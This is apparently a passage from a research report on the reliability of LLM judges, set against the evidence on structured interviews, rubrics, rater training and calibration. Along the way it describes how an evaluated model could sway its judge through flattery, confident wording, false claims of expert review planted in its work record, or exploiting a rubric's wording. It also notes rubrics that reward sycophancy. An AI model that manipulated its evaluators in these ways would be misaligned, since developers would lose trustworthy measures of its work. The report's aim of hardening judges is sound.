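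Claims of authority can also sway judges that are able to check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers falsely told the judges that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that a judge had got right without the note. In 67 percent of these reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the model investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

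The researchers put this note in the judge's own instructions, where an evaluated model could not normally plant it. When they placed it in the middle of the record of the agent's work, which is closer to what an evaluated model could do, it had roughly half the effect. So recent judges seem to give the text they evaluate less weight than their instructions, but they don't ignore it. As with the interview answers, confident wording had more effect than tentative wording.

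### Warnings and reasoning as remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution's quality. On the one benchmark they tried, the instruction weakened appeals to consistency and pity but did not work against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Kharchenko and colleagues told their judges not to penalise hedging, and the average score gap between confident and hedged answers fell only from 0.67 to 0.60 points.

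Cai and colleagues compared five one-sentence instructions on ten judges that saw persuasive explanations. The two most effective did not mention persuasion. An instruction to be conservative about accepting answers increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent, and an instruction to work out an answer before judging increased it by 13 percent. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive had less effect. This makes sense if the main fault is a lowered threshold for accepting answers, because being conservative means raising that threshold. However, the effect varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1 point, so developers need to test it on the judge they plan to use.

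Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the bias worse in the mathematics experiment. The judge often used the persuasive sentence in its justification and then gave a higher score. Kharchenko and colleagues got better results by combining the warning with a request for reasoning and examples of equivalent answers. The average gap fell to 0.52 points, but for two of the seven models it was larger than with no remedy.

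Models trained to reason before they answer may behave differently from older models that are only told to. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking made them more consistent under every bias tested, including claims of majority support. For most of the biases, consistency rose from 83–91 percent to 91–94 percent. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on general decisions rather than judging and found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of them.

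Reasoning may help against some influences and not others. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference or an emotional appeal. The average reduction was 65 percent in one set of decisions and much smaller in another. In both sets, reasoning more than tripled the effect of worked examples. The models appeared to discount social pressure on principle but treat the examples as evidence about the task. If LLM judges do the same, reasoning should help more against a compliment than against a plausible explanation or a false claim about past verdicts.

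Longer investigation did not protect the Claude judges from the false expert note either. Brown and colleagues found that the note overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts in cases the judges had investigated for longer. That may be partly because difficult cases take longer and their verdicts are easier to overturn.

Developers can also train the judge itself. Kharchenko and colleagues report that further training reduced the score gap between confident and hedged answers by 66 percent, to 0.23 points. But they lacked the resources to train the two largest models, one of which had by far the largest gap. For the five models they did train, the gap fell by 59 percent, from 0.55 to 0.23 points. Their training objective rewards the judge for scoring both versions of an answer alike but not for telling good answers from bad, so a judge could satisfy it by giving every answer the same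 low score.

A remedy can also make a judge ignore useful information. Brown and colleagues found that simple fixes prevented some harmful reversals but also blocked corrections of wrong verdicts. Training can avoid this problem. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes a way to train models to verify claims of authority instead of trusting them. When the claim supported the correct answer, models trained this way accepted it 89 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for untrained models.

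## Why structured interviews predict better

Warnings alone did little to stop LLM judges from responding to persuasion. Interview researchers have put more effort into making the interview itself more structured. In most analyses, structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, but researchers disagree about how much better and why. The reason matters because, if structure works only by making interviewers more consistent, it would do little to improve an LLM judge that is already consistent.

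### The 15 components

Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) divided interview structure into 15 components, seven for the interview's content and eight for the evaluation of answers. Levashina and colleagues had 30 experts rate how well each component fitted each group. Fourteen clearly fitted their original group, and the experts were unsure only about where "controlling other information" belonged. Levashina and colleagues also counted how often each component appeared in 104 interviews described in publications from 1997 to 2010.

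| Group | Component | Share of the 104 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Choose better types of questions, such as ones about past behaviour | 78% |
| Content | Ask every applicant the same questions | 74% |
| Content | Base the questions on an analysis of the job | 71% |
| Content | Limit prompting and follow-up questions | 27% |
| Content | Hold a longer interview or ask more questions | 19% |
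| Content | Control other information, such as test scores | 17% |
| Content | Take no questions from the applicant until afterwards | 6% |
| Evaluation | Rate each answer, or use several scales | 71% |
| Evaluation | Use anchored rating scales | 66% |
| Evaluation | Train the interviewers | 52% |
| Evaluation | Use more than one interviewer | 45% |
| Evaluation | Take detailed notes | 19% |
| Evaluation | Keep the same interviewers for all applicants | 13% |
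| Evaluation | Combine the ratings by a statistical rule | 11% |
| Evaluation | Don't discuss applicants between interviews | 4% |

The average interview had about six components. The true shares may be higher because some publications probably left out details, and ordinary employers may differ from researchers. *Developing a Nomological Network for Interview Structure* (Chapman and Zweig, 2005) surveyed 812 interviewees and 592 interviewers and found only four dimensions of structure: consistent questions, standardised evaluation, sophisticated questions and rapport building.

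### How large the advantage is

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 106 results for structured interviews and 39 for unstructured ones. The average correlation with job performance was 0.24 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones. By Dunlap's formula, these correlations mean that the better-rated of two random applicants would also be the better worker 58 percent of the time with a structured interview and 56 percent with an unstructured one.

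That is a small advantage, but it may understate what an employer would gain. Researchers can compute a correlation only if interviewers record ratings, so even the unstructured interviews in the analysis probably had more structure than a typical hiring conversation.

McDaniel and colleagues then corrected the averages for error in supervisors' ratings of job performance, which raised the correlations to 0.31 and 0.23. Correcting for range restriction as well raised them to 0.44 and 0.33.

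Range restriction arises because an employer can observe the job performance only of people it hired. Suppose interviewers rate applicants from 1 to 5 and the employer hires only those with a 4 or a 5. A study of the new employees can test whether the 5s work better than the 4s, but it has no information about the 1s and 2s. With so little variation in the ratings, the correlation comes out lower than it would among all applicants. The usual correction starts from U, the standard deviation of ratings among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired:

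corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

McDaniel and colleagues had an average U of about 1.47. For unstructured interviews, the formula turns 0.23 into 0.33.

Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014), in *Moving Forward Indirectly*, found a much larger advantage. They sorted 92 results by four levels of structure and reported corrected validities of 0.20, 0.46, 0.71 and 0.70, from the least structured to the most. All of the gain came from the first two steps. Their corrections for range restriction were larger than earlier ones, which helps explain values as high as 0.71.

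Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that such corrections had inflated the estimates for many hiring methods. Their own average estimates are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

### The dispute over range restriction

McDaniel and colleagues knew the range restriction in only 14 studies, and they applied the average to all the others. Sackett and colleagues object that those 14 were not typical. To calculate range restriction, a researcher needs the ratings of all applicants, which are normally available only when the employer interviewed applicants and followed up the ones it hired. But in about 80 percent of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods, researchers tested people who already had the job. The employer had hired them by some other method, so the range of their ratings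 in the interview being studied was much less restricted.

Sackett and colleagues calculated that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on the interview rating alone, the standard deviation of the ratings falls to 60 percent of its original value, and U is 1.67. If the employer instead hires on another measure that correlates at 0.50 with the interview, the standard deviation stays at 90 percent or more unless the employer takes fewer than about one applicant in ten. The proper correction is then usually below 10 percent. McDaniel and colleagues' correction added roughly 40 percent to the validity estimates for both kinds of interview.

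If both estimates were overcorrected by a similar amount, removing the excess lowers them but barely changes how they compare. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, used a correction that does change the comparison. If employers didn't use the interview under study to hire, they can't have selected people for the random errors in its ratings, so any loss of range must have come from the error-free part. Unstructured ratings contain more error, so the same overall loss of range implies a greater loss in their error-free part and calls for a larger correction. Oh and colleagues reanalysed McDaniel's data this way and got a validity of 0.56 for both structured and unstructured interviews.

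They also adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. The method assumes that results scatter evenly around their average and fills in any that seem to be missing. It added 19 low results for structured interviews and none for unstructured ones, which reduced the structured average to 0.45. Oh and colleagues treat this as a test of the estimate's sensitivity, since nobody can check whether the 19 studies exist. Without correction for range restriction, the same adjustment leaves the two averages almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.19.

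| Analysis | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, no corrections | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, both corrections | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Oh and colleagues, before adjusting for publication bias | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Oh and colleagues, after adjusting for it | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues, lowest and highest levels | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.42 |

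The estimate of 0.56 for both structured and unstructured interviews depends on McDaniel's average figure for range restriction, which Oh and colleagues applied to every study. If Sackett and colleagues are right that most studies had little range restriction, the extra upward correction for unstructured interviews largely disappears.

Critics reply that the loss may be larger. Oh, Le and Roth described conditions under which range restriction matters even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions can occur, but only when the original hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the new one and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions. Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for mental ability even when they give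 no test, because education and interviews both reflect it.

A similar objection seems stronger for interviews, since nearly every employee had to pass one to be hired. But McDaniel and colleagues mention 41 results in which two interviewers saw the same applicants on separate occasions, and the two interviewers' ratings correlated at only 0.52 on average. By Sackett and colleagues' arithmetic, hiring on one such interview would usually reduce the spread of ratings in another by only about a tenth.

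Sackett and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the size of the correction, and structured interviews probably do predict better. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Kulikowski points out that their estimate for structured interviews comes from 7,864 people, compared with 88,894 for tests of mental ability. It also varies widely between settings, with an 80 percent credibility interval from 0.18 to 0.66. An interview that asks poorly chosen questions in a fixed order still counts as structured, but its validity may be near the bottom of that range.

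### Testing the reliability explanation

Structure could improve prediction just by reducing random error. The limit that reliability sets on validity, mentioned earlier, follows from this formula:

validity = correlation of error-free ratings with performance × √reliability

The formula also shows how much a gain in reliability should raise validity. The reliabilities given earlier were 0.37 for unstructured interviews and 0.59 for highly structured ones. McDaniel and colleagues' uncorrected validity for unstructured interviews was 0.18, so error-free ratings would have a validity of 0.18/√0.37, or about 0.30. If structure changed only reliability, structured interviews should have a validity of 0.30 × √0.59, or 0.23. The actual figure was 0.24, so reliability could explain nearly all of the advantage of structured interviews.

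The same calculation does not explain the gap in Sackett and colleagues' estimates. Better reliability would raise validity from 0.19 to only 0.24, far below the 0.42 estimated for structured interviews. Both calculations are approximate because the reliabilities and validities come from different sets of studies, but the contrast between them is large. Reliability can explain a smaller share of structured interviews' advantage if that advantage is large.

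Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested whether structured interviews predict better because their ratings are more reliable. They removed the estimated effect of rating error in four data sets and compared the two kinds of interview again. The two predicted equally well in one data set, structured interviews still predicted better in another, and unstructured interviews predicted better in the remaining two. They also found that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicted job performance as well as one structured interview with a single interviewer. This is roughly what one would expect if reliability were the main difference, since averaging reduces random error without improving the questions.

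Some of the error in interview ratings comes from applicants, who answer differently from one occasion to the next. McDaniel and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.81 when several interviewers rated the same interview, compared with 0.52 for separate interviews. They attribute the difference, 29 percent of the variation in ratings, to these changes in applicants' answers. Disagreement between interviewers who heard the same answers accounted for another 19 percent.

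### Better questions and less irrelevant information

Structured interviews also tend to ask better questions. McDaniel and colleagues found a corrected validity of 0.50 for situational interviews, which ask what applicants would do in a given work situation. It was 0.39 for other job-related interviews and 0.29 for interviews in which psychologists assessed personal traits. This comparison mixes the effects of content and structure, because all the situational interviews were structured and most of the psychological ones were not. The situational average also comes from only 946 people.

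Research on other hiring methods gives some support to the idea that structured interviews predict better because their questions are job-related. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed for a particular job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, generally predicted performance better than measures of general ability or personality. But job-related questions can't be the whole explanation. When McDaniel and colleagues looked only at job-related interviews, the structured ones still had a validity of 0.44 and the unstructured ones 0.33, the same as in the full set.

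The advantage disappeared for performance in training, with 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones. If structure only reduced error in the ratings, it should have helped there too. Oh and colleagues suggest that unstructured ratings are more closely related to general mental ability, which predicts training success well. However, about 80 percent of the people in the unstructured training results came from a single study, so this exception is weaker evidence than its large sample suggests.

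Third, structure may keep irrelevant information out of the rating. Levashina and colleagues describe an experiment by Kutcher and Bragger on bias against overweight applicants. Structuring the questions reduced the bias, but it disappeared only when the evaluation was structured too. Interviewers can see an applicant's weight whatever they ask, so it can still affect the score if only the questions are structured.

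Even relevant information may make interviewers' judgments less accurate if they use it badly. McDaniel and colleagues found that interviews had a validity of 0.26 when interviewers could see applicants' mental test scores and 0.45 when they could not, even though the scores themselves help predict performance. They call the result tentative because most studies didn't report whether interviewers had seen the scores.

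### Impression management in structured interviews

Structure only partly weakens the effect of flattery and self-promotion, which it should do if it excludes irrelevant information. Levashina and colleagues cite the meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, in which the correlation between verbal impression management and ratings was 0.27 in interviews with little structure and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.30.

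When random error shrinks, ratings correlate more strongly with everything that steadily influences them, including things that shouldn't, such as flattery. The increase in reliability from 0.37 to 0.59 would by itself have raised the correlation for verbal tactics from 0.27 to about 0.34. It fell to 0.17 instead, so structure must have done something besides making the ratings more consistent, unless the two groups of studies differed in some other way.

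A good deal of influence remains. Levashina and colleagues pooled the results from structured interviews alone and found these correlations with the ratings:

| Tactic | Correlation with the rating | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | 0.26 | 2,202 |
| Nonverbal tactics | 0.18 | 1,562 |
| Other-focused tactics, such as ingratiation | 0.13 | 2,024 |
| Defensive tactics | 0.12 | 2,075 |

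The 0.13 for other-focused tactics matches the earlier average for interviews in general, so there is little sign that structure protects against ingratiation in particular. The 0.26 for self-promotion is harder to interpret, because questions about past behaviour ask applicants to describe their achievements, and an honest, relevant answer may count as self-promotion. In four studies that compared question types, applicants promoted themselves about half a standard deviation more when asked about past behaviour than when asked about hypothetical situations. Ingratiation was somewhat more common with hypothetical questions, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

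Giving the interviewer more evidence and making claims easier to check might also help. In a study by Tsai, Chen and Chiu, self-promotion had no significant effect on the outcome of longer interviews, perhaps because the interviewer had more evidence. McFarland, Ryan and Kriska found that fewer applicants used impression management in interviews for a promotion. Levashina and colleagues think this is because the employer could quickly check their claims.

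### What follows for judges that are already reliable

An LLM judge's scores usually contain much less random error than an interviewer's. Suppose a judge repeats its verdicts with a reliability of 0.95, as two judges did in tests by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, and its scores correlate at 0.50 with true quality. Making it perfectly consistent would raise that correlation only to 0.50/√0.95, or 0.51. For an unstructured interviewer with the same initial correlation but a reliability of 0.37, removing all random error would raise it to 0.82. A developer therefore gains almost nothing by adding structure to a reliable judge only to make it more consistent. High reliability also leaves little random error to mask a steady preference for flattery or confident wording.

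However, a reliability of 0.95 for repeated verdicts does not account for variation in the evaluated model's outputs. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated verdicts on one output are like several interviewers rating the same interview, and McDaniel and colleagues found more error between interviews than between raters. A developer can usually estimate a model's ability better by collecting more outputs on more tasks than by having the judge score the same output again.

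Benchmarks already include several of the 15 components. Every model typically gets the same tasks, the same judge scores all the outputs, and the software keeps a complete record. But this doesn't ensure that the tasks resemble the model's intended work, or that the judge scores only what matters for that work. A developer testing a customer-service model could start, as a job analyst would, by finding out which requests customers make and which mistakes do the most harm. Tasks that test whether the model wrongly promises refunds would probably predict its performance better than general questions about helpfulness, even if the judge scored both with equal consistency.

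## Rating each criterion separately on a defined scale

A test built from realistic refund requests can still mislead if the judge gives each reply one overall mark, because a friendly tone may then make up for a false promise. Employers have the same problem with interview answers. To reduce it, they define what each score means and have interviewers practise on examples, then rate each of a real applicant's answers separately.

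### How interviewers use defined scales

An interviewer who gives a single rating after an hour has forgotten many details and may rely on a general liking for the applicant instead. If the interviewer rates each answer separately, every score has to be based on something the applicant said in that answer. An anchored rating scale also describes what kind of answer earns each score. For a question about a missed deadline, a 1 might mean that the applicant blamed a colleague, a 3 that they told the client late but proposed a new date, and a 5 that they warned the client early and agreed on a new plan. Matching an answer to a description is less prone to a halo effect than turning a general impression into a number.

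Levashina and colleagues summarise Taylor and Small's meta-analysis of 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Average validity was 0.35 with anchored scales, which describe the kind of answer that earns a given rating, and 0.26 without them. Reliability between interviewers was 0.77 with the scales and 0.73 without them. That small gain in reliability alone would raise validity only from 0.26 to about 0.27, so the scales seem to do more than reduce random error. The descriptions may direct interviewers' attention to the parts of an answer that matter for the job. But employers who take the trouble to write them may also write better questions, and comparing different interviews can't separate the two explanations.

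Maurer found that anchored scales made ratings more accurate, and that job experts who used them rated no better than non-experts. In a study by Reilly and colleagues, the scales reduced bias against applicants with disabilities, and reduced it more when all five points had a description than when only the highest and lowest did. This result is the most relevant to flattery, because a disability, like a compliment, can affect a rating without changing the quality of the answer.

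Interviewers also need to agree on what the descriptions mean. In frame-of-reference training, they learn a standard for each quality, rate sample performances and compare their scores with the correct ones. *Beyond rating accuracy* traces the method to Bernardin and Buckley, who proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to rater error training. That training taught raters to avoid mistakes such as halo, and its results had been inconsistent. Warning an LLM judge to ignore persuasion is a similar approach and also had inconsistent results.

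*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. One of the largest improvements was in the kind of accuracy that halo damages, Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's scores on one quality put people in the right order.

The size of the benefit is less certain. *Rater training*, an experiment on the components of such training, points out that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy compared with a stricter control group.

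### Writing the criteria for an LLM judge

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a software framework for LLM judging. The paper distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score several criteria separately.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) used analytic rubrics for 528 of the 820 problems in its benchmark of everyday reasoning, with a median of six criteria per problem. Experts wrote criteria that each covered one point, did not overlap, and together covered the whole ideal answer. A judge also had to be able to apply each criterion without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets that requirement, but "Calculates the length of side AB" does not, because a judge could accept a wrong number stated confidently. The researchers tried the rubrics on several judges and rewrote criteria that repeatedly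 got low-confidence verdicts. Each problem took about 11 hours of work, including writing and reviewing the problem itself.

Splitting quality into criteria doesn't protect a judge from flattery if one of the criteria rewards it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would score a false answer that agrees with the user above one that corrects them.

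Developers also have to choose whether to split the answer or the reference into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judges that checked each claim in the answer against the reference with judges that looked in the answer for each claim in the reference. On one set of questions, half of the answers contained only the first half of the reference information. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of these as incomplete when it split the answer, because every claim in them was correct. It recognised 87 percent when it split the reference, and about 46 percent with a holistic rubric that split neither. For common misconceptions, where the fault is a false claim rather than an omission, splitting the answer worked at least as well as the holistic rubric.

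These results depend on counting every omission as a fault. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. On those labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the holistic rubric. A developer worried about pleasant but evasive replies should probably use the strict standard and split the reference.

### Defining the levels

A rubric should also define each score. In one prompt from *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of how judges use rating scales, a response can get 5 out of 5 only if it is hard to find any flaw, and even a minor flaw limits it to 4. The correctness criterion also states that presentation, style and length are irrelevant.

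*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested a prompt that named its levels without defining them. Nine models rated answers to ten behavioural interview questions, such as how the applicant had handled a conflict. The prompt asked each model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and choose one of five ratings:

| Rating | Share of the 4,600 ratings |
|---|---|
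| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The researchers summarised this distribution as an effective number of levels:

effective levels = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of ratings at each level, and unused levels add nothing to the sum. The result was 2.03. It would be 5 if the models used all five levels equally and 1 if they always chose the same one.

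The researchers conclude that the scale had collapsed, but the answers they chose may have caused much of the narrowness. They took one answer per question from a popular collection of interview advice, so all ten were presumably decent and none was deliberately bad. A good interviewer might also have rated most of them "Leaning Hire". The study had no human ratings and no version of the prompt with defined levels, so we can't tell whether definitions would have spread the scores.

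The narrow range also makes the reliability results harder to interpret. The reliability of repeated ratings was between 0.16 and 0.85, depending on the model. It was only 0.34 for GPT-5.4 mini, but that model's average ratings hardly differed between questions. Reliability compares the differences between answers with random variation, so it can be low even for a judge that nearly always gives the same rating.

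More detailed definitions may do more to make scores consistent than to help judges tell better responses from worse ones. In a test on conversations, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but hardly improved the judges' ability to distinguish between responses of different quality.

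### One criterion per call

A developer can ask for all the scores in one call to the model or make a separate call for each criterion. In a single call, the scores the model has already written become part of the input for the next one, so a high score for tone could raise the score for accuracy. Separate calls prevent this, but each call still contains the whole response, so its tone could still affect the accuracy score.

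*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each. For Qwen3-32B, the methods agreed on 88.7 percent of individual criteria, but they agreed on every criterion in only 36 percent of the conversations. Random variation can't explain the differences, since the models' verdicts matched at least 98 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a run. The comparison does not establish which method is more accurate.

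Such changes are not necessarily halo, which would make the scores for different criteria more alike. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges often gave similar scores across criteria even when a response was objectively weaker on some of them. The tendency was strong for creative writing, which the judges scored with holistic rubrics, and weaker for role-playing, where they deducted points for specific faults. The difference may come from the scoring method, the task or both.

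*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo more directly. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, usually three times each. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and the rest were American essays in English. The Brazilian rubric has five criteria, including grammar and argument, each scored out of 200 points.

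Good writers tend to do well on several criteria, so a correlation between scores isn't enough to prove halo. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A positive correlation means that when a judge's grammar score is higher than predicted, its argument score tends to be too. On the Portuguese essays, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

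Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLM judges might show more halo than trained humans, but the humans had rated different essays in a different language. A second comparison used the same English essays and criteria for both:

| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

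No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second comparison was planned after the first result was known. The estimates also depend on the method, since the same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only human scores. The study therefore gives no credible sign that LLM judges show more halo than trained humans, but it doesn't prove that they show less.

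Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays this way, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six judges. This was an exploratory test on one kind of essay, and a lower halo effect does not guarantee more accurate scores.

Judges can also share errors that rating each criterion in a separate call does not remove. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges rate 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human ratings. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings, whether the LLM judges rated each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric at once.

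The researchers also looked at the cases where Jev, a typed decision model, was most confident but wrong. When the LLM judges rated each criterion in a separate call, 96 percent of their verdicts on those cases repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Separate calls may still be worth using to reduce halo. They require one request per criterion, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less than the number of requests.

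### Scored examples and calibration

Putting scored examples in the prompt is the closest counterpart to frame-of-reference training. A template in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge an earlier question from the same category with a response and its score out of ten, followed by the new response. This gives the judge a standard but no practice with feedback, which is the part of the training that improved human raters' accuracy in the stricter experiment. Developers can partly make up for this by comparing the judge's scores with human ones and revising the rubric where they differ.

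Developers can also use human scores to correct the judge's severity, its steady tendency to score lower or higher than other raters. In Sunkavalli's study, which scored Portuguese essays out of 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every essay's score doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who checked only correlations would have missed the largest difference between the judges.

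Trained human raters varied much less in severity than the LLM judges. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. A range tends to grow with the number of raters, but even after allowing for that, the LLM judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

Narrower criteria may reduce these differences in leniency, because a check for one specific fact leaves the judge less to decide than a 200-point scale for argument. The five judges that Patel and colleagues used differed in leniency by at most 8.2 percentage points, compared with 21.9 percent of the scale for Sunkavalli's 12 judges on the Portuguese essays. The judges and tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists in which a response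 must pass every check, also found that strictness depended more on the content of the checks than on which model applied them.

The simplest calibration is to have people score a sample of essays, compare their average with the judge's, and shift all the judge's scores by the difference. Sunkavalli measured the remaining error as a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. On essays outside the sample, the average error across all judges fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten essays therefore gave most of the benefit, and 30 gave nearly all of it.

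The reason the error stays so high is that a judge has two kinds of error:

(total error)² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)²

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a total error of 243 points and an average error of 189. Correcting the average error perfectly would still leave an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points, because the judge was too harsh on some essays and too generous on others by different amounts.

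Calibration greatly changed pass-or-fail decisions but did not make them reliable. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. A decision counts as wrong here if it disagrees with scores from essay-correction websites, which also contain errors.

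A calibration also stops being valid when the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer who switched versions without recalibrating would have seen scores drop sharply even though the writing had not changed. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

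Correcting a judge's average score does not remove its bias toward flattery. If a judge adds half a point to flattering responses, and half the responses are flattering, its average will be a quarter of a point too high. Subtracting a quarter of a point from every score corrects the average, but flattering responses keep their half-point advantage.

### Whether the judge applies the criterion

All of these steps assume that the judge compares the response with the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained small classifiers on the rubrics without the responses, and the classifiers still predicted an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts better than chance, in some cases scoring above 0.8 on standard measures.

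That result could occur even if the judge applied every criterion correctly. A criterion that requires the correct starting dose of a particular drug is harder to meet than one that requires advice to see a doctor, so a classifier could learn which criteria responses usually fail.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests with the same judge, Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first, another model wrote one response to satisfy a medical criterion and one to violate it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8 percent of responses by one model and 32.2 percent of those by another.

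Some of the failures may come from the test materials rather than the judge. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the paired responses and the reversed criteria. The researchers checked their quality, but some may not have been true opposites. The judge was also a small, older model, so stronger judges may do much better. Developers can easily run the test on their own rubric by writing a few pairs of responses that differ only on the criterion being tested.

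### A flattering wrong answer

This example uses invented scores and the shop from earlier, which has a 30-day return period for electronics. A customer asks whether they can return headphones they bought 45 days ago. A model replies: "What a sharp question! Careful customers like you are a pleasure to help. You have 60 days, so just bring the headphones and your receipt to any store."

Suppose a holistic prompt includes the shop's policy and asks for an overall quality score from 1 to 10. The judge might give the reply a 7 because it is clear, warm and practical, but only a 6 if the compliments were removed. The judge deducts a few points for the wrong return period, but the prompt has no rule for how many to deduct.

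A split rubric scores the same reply in four separate calls:

| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | States a period other than 30 days | States no period | States 30 days | 0 |
| This customer's case | Says the return is possible | Leaves it unclear | Says the return is too late | 0 |
| Next step | Suggests no option open to the customer | Names one, such as a warranty claim | Names one and explains how to use it | 0 |
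| Courtesy | Rude | Neutral | Polite | 2 |

The total is 2 out of 8. If the judge follows the definitions, the compliments can affect only the courtesy score, where they add at most one point to an otherwise neutral reply. The developer can limit their influence further by giving courtesy less weight.

All four calls still include the compliments, so if flattery made the judge slightly more lenient in each one, the total would rise just as a holistic score would. A narrow criterion isn't enough to prevent this. Cai and colleagues asked their judges only whether an answer was correct, and plausible explanations still misled many of them. The split rubric improves on those prompts by stating the correct return period, so the judge only has to compare two numbers. It would offer less protection for a criterion such as "gives sound advice". A model may also learn to exploit the wording of a rubric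 that works well on ordinary responses.

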